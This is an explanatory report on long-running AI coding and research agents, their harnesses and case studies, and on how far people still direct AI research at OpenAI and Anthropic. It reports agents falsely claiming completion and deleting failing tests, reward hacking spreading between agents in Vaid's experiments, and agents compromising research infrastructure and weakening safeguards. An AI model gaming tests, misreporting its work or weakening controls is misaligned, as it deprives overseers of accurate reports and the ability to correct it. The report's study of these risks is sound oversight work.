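Developers can also save the procedure for a kind of task. In Codex, a "skill" is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent can use whenever the task comes up. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Among OpenAI's own staff, the share was 96.2%. Some skills come with the product, such as one for generating images, so using a skill doesn't show that a person wrote down how to do the work. But the growth came mainly from skills bundled with connections to other software and from custom skills, which can hold a team's writing standards or a research procedure.

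For jobs that last many sessions, Anthropic recommends keeping the project's instructions in CLAUDE.md, using a changelog as long-term memory, and giving the agent a test suite or a trusted earlier program to compare its results with, according to dig.watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing*. A person supplies the instructions and the standard of success, while the changelog carries a record of each session into the next. If the agent writes in it that a method failed, the agent may avoid that method in later sessions even though nobody decided to rule it out.

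It is less clear how much standing files affect an agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (September 2025) left that question for future research and proposed experiments that would give agents identical tasks with files of different quality. Researchers have since begun to study parts of the question. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) cites work on how a file's structure affects whether agents follow it, and on common mistakes developers make when setting up these files.

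Standing files also make it harder to measure who instructs an agent. Anthropic's model credited each decision to the user or to Claude, but a project's file may contain a rule that the user's colleague wrote months earlier. If the agent follows that rule without the user mentioning it, neither of them made the decision. A rule written once can also apply to hundreds of runs, so people can send fewer messages while their instructions affect just as much of the work. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a survey of how people and AI divide up research, similarly argues that a rising ratio of agent actions to human judgements is not evidence of growing autonomy, because each judgement now affects more actions.

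The person who wrote a rule may no longer be thinking about it when the agent applies it. Suppose the engineer puts the payment system off limits in March because a colleague is rewriting it, and the colleague finishes in May. Unless someone deletes the rule, the nightly agent will still be leaving faults there unfixed in December, following an instruction the engineer would no longer give.

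## Who connects one piece of work to the next?

Instructions have no effect until something starts the agent, shows it what happened in earlier runs and puts its output to use. Until recently, people did most of this by hand. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes starting work on an experimental web browser at Cursor by asking a model for a detailed plan, then telling it to "keep going" whenever it stopped. The model lost track of its work and reported success long before it had finished. Dividing the plan into tasks for several agents increased the output, but someone still had to start each agent and prompt it to continue when it stopped, and the agents couldn't pass anything to one another.

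In the most automated deployments of late 2026, software makes nearly all the connections between pieces of work. Much of that software follows fixed rules that a person wrote, so people can stop making these connections themselves without leaving them to a model's judgement.

### What replaced the manual work

| What a person used to do | What does it now |
|---|---|
| Remind the agent of earlier work | Progress notes and memory files |
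| Restart the agent when it stops | A loop that opens a new session |
| Start work at the right moment | A timer, or a monitor that waits for an event |
| Decide what comes next | A task queue or a planning agent |
| Copy results from one agent to another | A shared code repository or a written handoff |
| Try the result and report what broke | Automatic tests and reviewing agents |
| Pick up the pieces after a crash | A saved record of completed steps |

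*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes one of the simplest combinations, the Ralph loop. A short script picks the next unfinished task from a list, adds any saved notes, and calls the agent. The script then runs the tests, writes the outcome in a progress file, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and returns to the list. The agent starts each round with no memory of the last one, so it relies on the files for what it needs to know about earlier work. Osmani says an engineer can build a working version in an evening.

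The tests matter because models tend to report unfinished work as complete. Osmani advises writing the conditions for completion in a separate file before the work starts, so that the agent can't quietly change them. The prompt in one of Anthropic's harnesses also forbids agents to remove or edit tests, because agents often delete failing ones.

Notes are less dependable than loops, since the agent usually writes them itself. Osmani thinks agents most often do things nobody asked for because repeated summaries of the goal lose detail. Lin's team had agents rewrite their notes often instead of adding to them. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes Intent, an open-source system for running many agents, in which a long-running agent can brief a fresh one and then retire. Intent's agents can also write small monitoring programs that wake them when there is something to do, so they don't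 have to keep checking whether a test run has finished.

### A parts order that takes more than three weeks

Outside programming, the hardest part of connecting one piece of work to the next is often waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When the stock of a part falls below its reserve level, the agent gets quotes, chooses a supplier and asks the procurement manager to approve the price. The manager takes two days to answer. The agent then places the order, and the goods arrive three weeks later.

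The agent works only in short bursts over those 23 days. If a person connected these bursts, she would have to reopen the session when the manager replied, remind the agent which supplier it had chosen, and check every so often whether the parts had arrived.

With durable execution, software does this instead. The software running the agent records the result of every step that involves the outside world. If the computer restarts on day ten, the program runs again from the beginning but skips each step that already has a recorded result, so it doesn't ask the suppliers for quotes again and can go back to waiting for the delivery. The agent also doesn't need to run while it waits. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for one such product, notes that agents spend most of their time waiting and explains which information survives while they hibernate.

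In the nightly repair example, a user who approved a command also restarted the run. Here the manager only has to decide about the price, because the software can wake the agent when the answer arrives.

Prakash stresses that saving progress doesn't guarantee a correct result. If the program crashes after the supplier accepts the order but before the software records it, the program may order the parts again when it restarts, unless someone has built in a way to recognise duplicates. The supplier may also raise the price after the agent places the order, in which case the manager has approved a price that no longer applies. Someone has to write a rule for this in advance, or the agent has to judge whether to ask for approval again.

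### Five systems that run with little help

The most detailed accounts of long unattended runs come from the people who built the systems. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a project at Anthropic in early 2026. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) covers a software product that a team at OpenAI built with Codex. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a later Cursor project in which agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had agents translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (Gergely) recounts that project chronologically and quotes Sumner. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) is the account of a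 single developer whose agents maintain eight code repositories.

| | Scale | Duration | Cost | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holloran | Eight repositories; 36 pull requests in one run | Five months | Not stated | Filed requests, settled decisions, reviewed and merged |
| Carlini | 16 agents; 100,000 lines of code | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Set the goal, built tests and the working environment |
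| Lopopolo | About a million lines; 1,500 pull requests | Five months | Not stated | Set priorities and acceptance criteria, validated outcomes |
| Lin (SQLite) | Four combinations of models | 73% to 85% of tests passed after four hours | $1,339 to $10,565 | Wrote the brief, reviewed the code and runs afterwards |
| Sumner | 64 agents; 535,496 lines to translate | 11 days | $165,000 at list prices | Wrote translation rules, fixed the workflow, verified and merged |

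All of these builders except Holloran work for companies that sell agents or models, and all five chose what to publish. Their accounts are good evidence that such runs are possible, but they don't show how often similar attempts fail.

#### Holloran's fleet

Five times a day, a timer on a small computer starts a script. The script loads the credentials, checks how much usage is left, and starts an orchestrator, a Claude Code session with a long specification. The orchestrator builds a queue in a fixed order: repositories whose main version is failing its tests, pull requests with failing tests, Holloran's review comments, and open requests by priority. The last item is a scan that turns follow-up ideas from earlier pull requests into new requests, so the agents create some of their own future work.

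Each task goes to a worker agent with a fresh copy of the code. The worker must run the repository's checks and send its changes to a separate reviewing agent, which sees only the changes and not the worker's reasoning. The worker fixes whatever the reviewer finds and tries again until the reviewer replies with exactly "No issues found".

Holloran still decides which changes to merge into the main version. The agents' account can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them, and the agents ask for his review only after every check has passed. When a task depends on a decision he has to make, the orchestrator writes a numbered question in a file. In one November run, the fleet opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 within a few hours. If that took three hours and he did nothing else, he spent an average of about five minutes on each.

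The orchestrator also writes a note whenever something breaks in an interesting way. After five months there were 98 notes, including some that correct earlier ones. Holloran says he misjudged how far to trust outside text, such as strangers' comments on pull requests.

#### The C compiler

Carlini's agents had no orchestrator. A loop opened a new session as soon as the last one ended, and each agent chose its own task, usually the next most obvious problem. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another. The nearly 2,000 sessions averaged about $10 each.

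Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment, and he kept changing them as the agents ran into trouble. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added a system that tested each change and enforced the results more strictly. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

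Without that change, the restart loop would have kept 16 agents working on the same bug. The loop could keep agents running, but a person had to notice that they had stopped making progress. The finished compiler could build Linux, though it still relied on GCC for one part of the job, and the code it produced ran slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

#### Cursor's agent teams

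Cursor's first attempt at coordination resembled Carlini's but went badly. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents of equal status used one shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks. Agents locked the file for too long or failed to unlock it, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Carlini's version may have worked better because it used a separate file for each task and left Git to settle conflicts.

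Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners divide the goal into tasks and can appoint planners below them, while workers each complete one task without contacting other workers. A worker finishes by writing a handoff with its results, concerns and any changes from the plan. The software delivers the handoff to the planner that requested the work. In a browser project run this way, agents made about ten million tool calls in a week, and nobody intervened after the start.

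People did intervene between runs. The agents had used outside libraries in a browser they were supposed to write from scratch, so Lin's team listed the forbidden libraries in the instructions for a later run. By the week without intervention, people had already learned from earlier failures what to put in the instructions.

In the SQLite project, Lin tested how much the linking software matters by giving an old and a new version the same models, task and time. After four hours, the new version's databases passed 73% to 85% of a hidden set of tests, and the old version's passed 11% to 77%. The choice of models also mattered much less with the new version. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version produced 68,000 commits in two hours and more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes before the team paused it. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Lin describes only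 one run of each combination, so chance could explain some of the difference, but probably not such a large gap in conflicts.

#### OpenAI's product and the Bun rewrite

In Lopopolo's project, agents took over much of the checking as well. An engineer describes a task, and Codex does the work, opens a pull request, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until those agents approve it. It often merges the change itself. People may review pull requests but don't have to. The team gave Codex direct access to the product's logs and screens, so engineers no longer had to copy information into the prompt. Single runs often last more than six hours, many of them while the engineers are asleep.

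The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. They then wrote their standards into the repository, and background agents now look for violations and propose repairs, most of which take under a minute to review. Lopopolo warns that all this depends on tools built for this repository and shouldn't be expected to work elsewhere without a similar investment.

Sumner's rewrite needed more attention at the beginning. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of Bun's 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full run, the agents were undoing one another's work with Git commands. He had Claude add a rule to the workflow forbidding those commands, then split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. Later, the agents worked on about 16,000 compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m. while the team slept.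 Bun's large existing test suite gave them a clear target. Willison (2026) later found the names of the new version's files inside Claude Code, which suggests that the new version was already running on many computers.

Smaller projects are changing in the same direction. Corwin used to spend an hour a night trying to finish one feature of a video game (*From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, 2026). His agents now work around the clock and complete about eight pull requests a day, and he spends that hour playing the game to find out whether it is fun.

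### Fixed rules and the model's judgement

Fixed software can connect a lot of work without any model. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that since mid-2024, about half of the company's pull requests have come from an automated system for routine changes, such as updating dependencies. Spotify later added a coding agent to this system. The developer behind pixari.dev deliberately keeps fixed software separate from the model. Ordinary scripts fetch data, move files and run tests, and call the model only when a step needs judgement.

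When a fixed rule links one piece of work to the next, the person who wrote the rule has made the decision in advance. Holloran's timer starts a run at 1:05 a.m. whatever the model produced the day before, and the limits on the agents' account stop them from merging even if a stranger's comment persuades one to try. His queue order is a weaker control because it works only if the orchestrator follows the instruction. Cursor's planners have more freedom than the orchestrator. They decide which tasks to create, so Lin could not have predicted what a given worker would be doing on day four.

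Fixed rules can also change without the deployer's knowledge, because most deployers use a harness that another company can update at any time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports 87 releases of Codex in December 2025, or nearly three a day. If a deployer installs updates automatically, her agent could resume, retry or summarise its work differently from one week to the next, even though she hasn't changed the model or the instructions.

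Agents also write more and more of the linking software. In Lopopolo's project, Codex wrote the test configuration, the release tools and the scripts that manage the repository. Claude edited Sumner's workflow at his request, and Intent's agents write their own monitors. Such programs are predictable once running, but a person controls them only if she has read them or at least decided what they must do. Control also depends on whether the agent can change them. One of Carlini's agents accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down the program that ran it.

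### How cheating spreads between linked agents

A shared record lets agents build on one another's work, but it can also spread bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Under the instructions, the agent was not allowed to write code to suit particular tests and had to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. It could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file with their teammates' code from the previous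 round. Software labelled each piece of code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

Agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

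Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then tested the label's effect more directly by changing it on identical code. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, but the record also contained a method that worked, which could explain why so many still copied it.

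In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheating code in the record still cheated. Systems like Holloran's and Lopopolo's use reviewing agents to decide whether work can move on. Vaid's result suggests that it also matters whether other agents can still read rejected work, though nobody has yet tested whether removing it helps.

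Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

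Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the software had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

The habit persisted much more within a continuing conversation than through notes passed to a new agent. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

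Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single bad test. The rates therefore can't be applied to ordinary deployments, where faulty tests may be rarer and cheating may take more effort.

Still, the experiments show a weakness in relying on fixed software to connect pieces of work. An automatic label that rewarded cheating influenced most of the agents more than a person's clear written rule against it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Lin's team scored the SQLite runs with such tests, without telling the agents that the tests existed, and then checked the code for shortcuts.

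### What still needs a person

Long unattended runs were not typical a year ago. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites research from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production ran for no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Even in the most automated systems, people still usually supply at least some of the following.

The human role in **merging** is shrinking most clearly, but unevenly. Holloran approves everything, while Lopopolo's agents often merge their own work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 87.5% for Cursor's agent to 33.3% for Claude Code. A person may still have read or merged some of the others without leaving a formal review. Microsoft's .NET team says it keeps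 full ownership of everything it ships. Of the 878 pull requests that a coding agent opened in its main repository over ten months, 535 were merged.

**Credentials** need less attention than they used to, because a person can grant access once and let software reuse it. Holloran's script loads them for every run, though his agents still stop for settings that only he can change. The deployer still decides what an agent may access. Osmani recommends storing credentials where model-written code can't reach them, so the agent can use a service without holding the password.

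**Release** is harder to judge because the builders say little about who gives final approval. The system described on pixari.dev never merges code, closes a support ticket or sends a message without a person's approval. But where software releases every merged change automatically, a deployer who lets agents merge also lets them release.

People's role in **payment** shows no clear sign of shrinking in these cases. The manager in Prakash's example approves the price, and Anthropic didn't give the Project Vend agent the means to pay. People also pay for the agents themselves. Osmani warns that without a spending limit, an agent can use up a week's budget in an afternoon.

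**Physical work** has barely changed. Better software can save the manufacturer's staff from chasing an order, but someone still has to make and deliver the parts, which takes up three weeks of the job.

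## How much of AI research do people still direct?

In late 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic do much of the work of research, while people still choose its direction. Both companies have begun to release figures on how much work they have handed to agents. There is less evidence that people choose the direction than that agents do the work, and most of it comes from the companies. AI companies have more reason than most deployers to hand work to agents, and fewer obstacles. Their researchers know the models well and can use versions that nobody outside the company has.

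### What OpenAI measured in September

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours in total for each day that a person worked. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than people's total working time.

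OpenAI's ratio measures how long agents run, not how much they produce. An agent may do a day's human work in an hour or spend eight hours on a dead end, and the ratio counts every hour the same. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) treated running time as output, taking the figure to mean that agents produce over three days of "research output" for every human day. The human side of the ratio also covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

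Use varied widely around the average. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. So the typical researcher probably ran agents for much less than 25 hours a day. Even so, the median amount of text that agents and chatbots produced for OpenAI's researchers was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*.

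OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

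An intern, as defined, works toward goals that people set, so reaching that milestone isn't evidence of whether people have begun to hand over the choice of what to research. An intern can also have help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

#### How much of the planning do agents do?

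OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the output.

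This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because OpenAI measured the amount of text. Suppose an agent reads the results of 30 experiments, recommends in 100 words that the team drop a line of research, and then writes 20,000 words of code for the next one. Planning would make up only 0.5% of its output, even if the team followed the recommendation without looking at the results. The planning share would be small if people made all the big decisions, but also if they usually accepted short recommendations from agents.

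Agents have also replaced some of the help that researchers used to give each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues who were having trouble with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI does not believe the questions moved to another channel run by people.

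### Success without help doubled by October

OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish research tasks with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

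Results varied widely by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. The other 75% were not necessarily failures, since they would include tasks an agent finished after one correction, so the summary of Udinmwen's (2026) article, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, goes too far in reporting a 75% failure rate.

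OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could move these numbers even if the agents stayed the same. Imagine a team that delegates only the two types of task above, and suppose the agents always succeed unaided on 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the coding:

| Share of delegated tasks that are monitoring | Unaided success on monitoring | Unaided success on coding | Overall |
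|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| 40% | 79% | 25% | 47% |

The overall rate rises by 16 percentage points (before rounding) only because the team delegates more of what agents are good at.

The published rate can also understate the agents' improvement. If researchers trust agents more, they may hand over difficult three-hour jobs they used to keep for themselves, and the agents would then fail more often. OpenAI's September figures suggest that both changes were under way, since agents were doing more monitoring and researchers were delegating more high-level work. People may also intervene less simply because they have more agents to watch. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving October's agents the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

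Spending is also hard to interpret. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, up 62% from September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $23,000, up 105%. OpenAI notes that people may have switched to more expensive models, and that changes to the models and harnesses also affect the total.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that the researchers value the agents highly, though nobody actually had to make the trade. A team that gave up 40% of its staff would also have fewer people to check the agents' work.

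### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have looked more closely at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly to analyse data.

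Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". Anthropic gives evaluators this access because it does not want to publish everything relevant to safety. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

#### How METR reached its estimate

METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

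Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. After weighing all its evidence, including what it could not publish, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

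METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. On this simple reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress about two-thirds faster than it would otherwise be.

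#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much the algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

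So outsiders can check the benchmark analysis better than they can check METR's overall judgement. Lorica reports, for example, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal for the future of human involvement, but as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.)

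In November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

The difference between Anthropic's public and private statements shows why the missing evidence matters. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the private indicators.

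The difference between 1.97 and two matters mainly because Anthropic made a doubling one of its safety thresholds. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects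 from future models.

#### Speed and direction

A doubled pace doesn't show who directs the research, because progress could double with agents writing all the code and people still choosing every experiment. METR provides more direct evidence, reporting that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life", meaning early indications that such contributions could come soon.

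METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which could have shown what the company's leaders prioritise. Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Solving a research problem and choosing one

Agents are much better at solving a known problem than at judging which problem or idea is worth pursuing. A research director needs both skills, and Anthropic and other groups have distinguished between them in tests of research ability.

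In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

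As the title suggests, the agents started from failures that were already well understood. People seem to have set the goals beforehand by deciding which ten failures mattered and how to measure them. This makes the agents' job much easier, because an agent with a score to improve can try one method after another and keep whatever works. The agent can't tell from the score whether the measure captures what people mean by deception, or whether an eleventh failure is more dangerous than the ten. The result is still important, since much ordinary research is finding a better method for a known problem.

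*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose between research ideas. For each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, a model has to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the third scored lower.

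The test has only 92 pairs, and tossing a coin for each would match the experts on at least 55 of them, or about 60%, roughly one time in 26. The best of several models could easily have been a little lucky, so the November scores don't prove that models have become worse at this. But the scores show no improvement over a period when models advanced quickly in mathematics and coding, and the gap between 60% and 77% is too large to be due to chance alone.

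A model could disagree with experts about which research idea is better and still be right. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an earlier experiment that used a firmer standard than expert preference. AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human experts. Models may therefore judge ideas fairly well when an experiment can settle the question within days, but poorly when people have to argue about what matters. METR's tests of judgement also suggest this. If so, people's role in choosing research will probably shrink first where an idea's value can be measured quickly.

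### Do people still set the priorities?

In its September report, OpenAI says people still choose what its research is for, judge which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide when to expand, pause or release a system. Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others.

People change OpenAI's research priorities. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's estimate of the work its researchers put into safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Managers typically make such hiring and staffing decisions, and nothing in the reports suggests that agents made these.

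People also decide when to pause AI research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

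The August restrictions also show the limits of such decisions. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. That rise made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total amount of training hardly changed. OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally flow to other uses when a company introduces new controls. An order to pause one model is therefore a much weaker control than a limit on all training.

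The claim that people judge ideas and results is the hardest to test. A researcher whose agents run for a combined 25 hours a day can't read everything they produce, so she has to rely on summaries, many of which agents will have written. She may choose freely among five promising results without knowing that an agent discarded a sixth. OpenAI's figures on planning wouldn't reveal this, because an agent can leave out a result without writing about it. TASTE gives her a good reason not to defer to an agent's choice of research, but it can't show how often researchers defer.

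### Signs that human decisions are becoming a formality

Suppose a research lead approves five experiments a week and spends two hours on each. Agents then start proposing 50 a week. If she still has ten hours, she can spend only 12 minutes on each. The company can still truthfully say that a person approves every experiment, but she now knows much less about what she is approving.

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight people achieve. In the example, the gap widened because the need for oversight grew tenfold while the lead's time stayed the same.

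The gap doesn't have to grow. Chan and colleagues point out that automation can give researchers more time for oversight, that agents leave more detailed records than people do, and that AI tools can help check those records. But researchers who no longer work directly with the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The empty office hours at OpenAI may be an early example, because engineers who no longer hear about their colleagues' problems have one less way to learn where the systems break.

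Their paper proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five of them could help to test whether people's decisions still matter:

| Metric | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | People adopt more of the agents' recommendations on what to train or deploy |
| How researchers spend their time | Time spent on each decision falls as the number of decisions rises |
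| Reviews of past oversight | Later checks find more serious errors in work that people approved |
| AI permission lists | Agents gain the right to start large training runs or change monitoring without approval |
| AI subversion incidents | Agents evade or weaken the controls on them more often |

None of these would be enough alone. If a research lead accepts 98% of the agents' recommendations, she may have stopped thinking about them, or the recommendations may be good. Chan and colleagues would be much more worried if AI use in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in AI-generated research both rose at once.

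A company could get a clearer answer by asking two groups of researchers to choose between the same projects. Both groups would see the raw results, but only one would also see an agent's recommendation. If that group nearly always followed the agent while the other often chose differently, the agent would in effect be making the decision. The company could also include a few seriously flawed recommendations and count how many of them the researchers reject. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a test.

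In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company can rely less and less on its models' written reasoning to check what they intend. Kahn quotes him as saying that the core challenge is to automate research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

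Companies may not want to publish the most useful metrics, since a record of high-stakes decisions would reveal a lot about their research plans. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies share some metrics only with outside auditors or key government officials. Anthropic has done part of this by letting METR see its data. But it refused to show the unredacted report to a parliamentary committee, so elected representatives still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

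## Does a person who supervises an agent control it?

A supervisor may be able to stop an agent without understanding its work well enough to know when to stop it. In one small experiment, people had about five minutes to check each of an agent's answers, and they accepted wrong answers in 22 of 48 cases. Interviews with developers suggest that everyday checking is often quicker.

### Formal and effective control

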